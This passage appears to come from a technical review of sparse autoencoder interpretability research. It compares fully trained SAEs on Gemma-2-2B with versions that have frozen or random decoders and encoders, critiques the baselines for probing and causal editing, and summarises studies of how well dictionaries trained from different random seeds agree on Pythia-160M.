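These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 atoms and an L0 of 160:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one atom | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
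| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how accurately a classifier recognises a concept, such as a profession or a language, using only the atom that best matches it. In causal editing, researchers change the SAE's coefficients to alter one fact without changing others. For example, after the edit, the model's output should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

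Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted SAEs match fully trained ones, and that current tests can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. But no restricted version matches the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder came closest on probing and the soft-frozen decoder on editing. Across three layers of two language models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even with only three runs per version.

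The editing scores should also be compared with a baseline of about 0.5. Each score is the average of two numbers, one for changing the chosen fact and one for preserving the others. An edit that does nothing would fail completely at the first and succeed at the second, so it would score about 0.5. One restricted SAE for Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, while the fully trained version scored 0.527. The frozen decoder's score in the table is only about a quarter as far above 0.5 as the trained SAE's.

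The soft-frozen decoder does much better, but its atoms aren't really random. An atom with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction $r$ can be

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u ,$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$. Training can point $u$ at a feature, which gives the atom a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such an atom has practically no chance of being able to align closely with a given feature, which is true. But it can still be far more closely related to that feature than a random vector would be. A stricter limit of 0.95 still allows a similarity of about 0.31. With that limit, explained variance fell to 0.69 and editing to 0.68.

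The probing result is harder to dismiss, because the SAE with a frozen decoder kept almost nine tenths of the trained SAE's gain over random guessing, which scores 0.5. But probing uses only the coefficients, which come from the encoder, and in that SAE the encoder was still trained. The SAE with a frozen encoder still scored 0.64. With over 70,000 atoms, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

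A soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. But only about 30% of the frozen encoder's atoms scored above 0.7, so random activation patterns were clearly worse, though not useless.

After 5% of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, even though most of its atoms had barely moved from their random starting directions. The later changes to the atoms may still matter for interpretability, since they may be what makes a usable atom meaningful.

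### Why Smith's random dictionary did so badly

Smith found that a random dictionary performed very poorly, which seems to contradict these results, but the two studies largely agree on reconstruction. The frozen decoder left 43% of the variance unexplained, nearly three times as much as the trained SAE.

The remaining difference probably comes from Smith's smaller dictionary and fewer active atoms. A large dictionary with many active atoms can reconstruct much of an input without having learned anything. For example, an input that points in a random direction in 2,304 dimensions has no structure to learn, but if an encoder picks the 160 best-matching atoms from 73,728 random ones, they can explain roughly 40% of its squared length. With 40 atoms from a dictionary of 16,384, this drops to about 15%.

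Korznikov and colleagues gave the table's frozen decoder another advantage by drawing its atoms from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations, so the atoms favoured directions in which activations vary a lot. With completely random directions, the decoder explained 43% of the variance instead of 57%.

A fair test of an SAE's dictionary should therefore compare it with a dictionary of random atoms of the same size, at the same L0. The test should include small values of L0, where random atoms are less likely to do well.

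### Dictionaries from different random seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that SAEs that start from different random weights don't end up with the same atoms. This suggests that the data alone doesn't determine the dictionary.

Nelson and colleagues measured the disagreement and tried to reduce it. They trained pairs of SAEs on Pythia-160M, each with 4,096 atoms and 40 active per input, and matched the atoms of each pair as well as possible. They tested a TopK SAE and three changes, each added to the one before:

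- *Signed coefficients*: the SAE keeps the 40 largest values regardless of sign. A normal TopK SAE often needs two opposite atoms for something that one atom with a signed coefficient can represent.
- *A penalty on overlap*: this discourages similar directions among atoms that are likely to be active together.
- *A multi-step encoder*: this repeats its calculation five times, like learned ISTA.

The overlap penalty is a practical substitute for the restricted isometry property, which nobody can check for every possible support. Nelson and colleagues check only supports suggested by the data. For a set $S$ of atoms, let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of the matrix of their inner products. The penalty is

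$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_i (\lambda_i - 1)^2 ,$$

which is zero if the atoms are perpendicular. For two atoms with an inner product of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, and the penalty is 0.81.

The third column below is converted from the published overlap scores:

| SAE for Pythia-160M | Similarity of matched atoms | Active atoms in common, out of 40 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | about 23 | 0.166 |
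| With signed coefficients | 0.87 | about 31 | 0.177 |
| With overlap penalty added | 0.86 | about 28 | 0.179 |
| With multi-step encoder added | 0.80 | about 22 | 0.148 |

Two ordinary TopK SAEs thus disagree about almost half the active atoms on a typical input. Signed coefficients increased agreement the most. The overlap penalty made the encoders agree less, but with orthogonal matching pursuit it raised the number of atoms shared by the codes on the two dictionaries from 23 to about 26. The multi-step encoder gave the best reconstructions but the least agreement.

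On artificial data with independent random atoms, the multi-step encoder had the opposite effect and made the SAEs agree almost perfectly on both atoms and codes. With a one-layer encoder, signed coefficients and the overlap penalty, matched atoms had a similarity of 0.93, but the codes shared only about 26 of 40 active atoms. Orthogonal matching pursuit raised this to 38 with the same dictionaries, so the encoder was clearly the weak part here. Nelson and colleagues think optimisation is the main remaining obstacle on real activations. Another possibility is that real activations have no single best sparse description.

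They also proved that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well with different active atoms, so a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. The three atoms in the plane are a simple example if negative coefficients are allowed, since $(1, 0.4, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0, -0.4)$ give the same vector. By a second theorem, two SAEs must have nearly the same atoms and codes if their reconstruction error is low, the atoms that occur together overlap little, and the supports are varied enough. The possible difference between the SAEs shrinks to zero as the error does. On Pythia, however, the error was still 15% to 18% of the squared length of the activations, so the theorem may guarantee little there.

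More agreement didn't lead to better scores on SAEBench. All four versions had a probing accuracy of about 0.91, and the ordinary TopK SAE was best at removing spurious correlations from a classifier. Agreement also doesn't show that the atoms are correct, because every run may find the same merged atom for "short" if the training objective favours it over the two features that the network represents.
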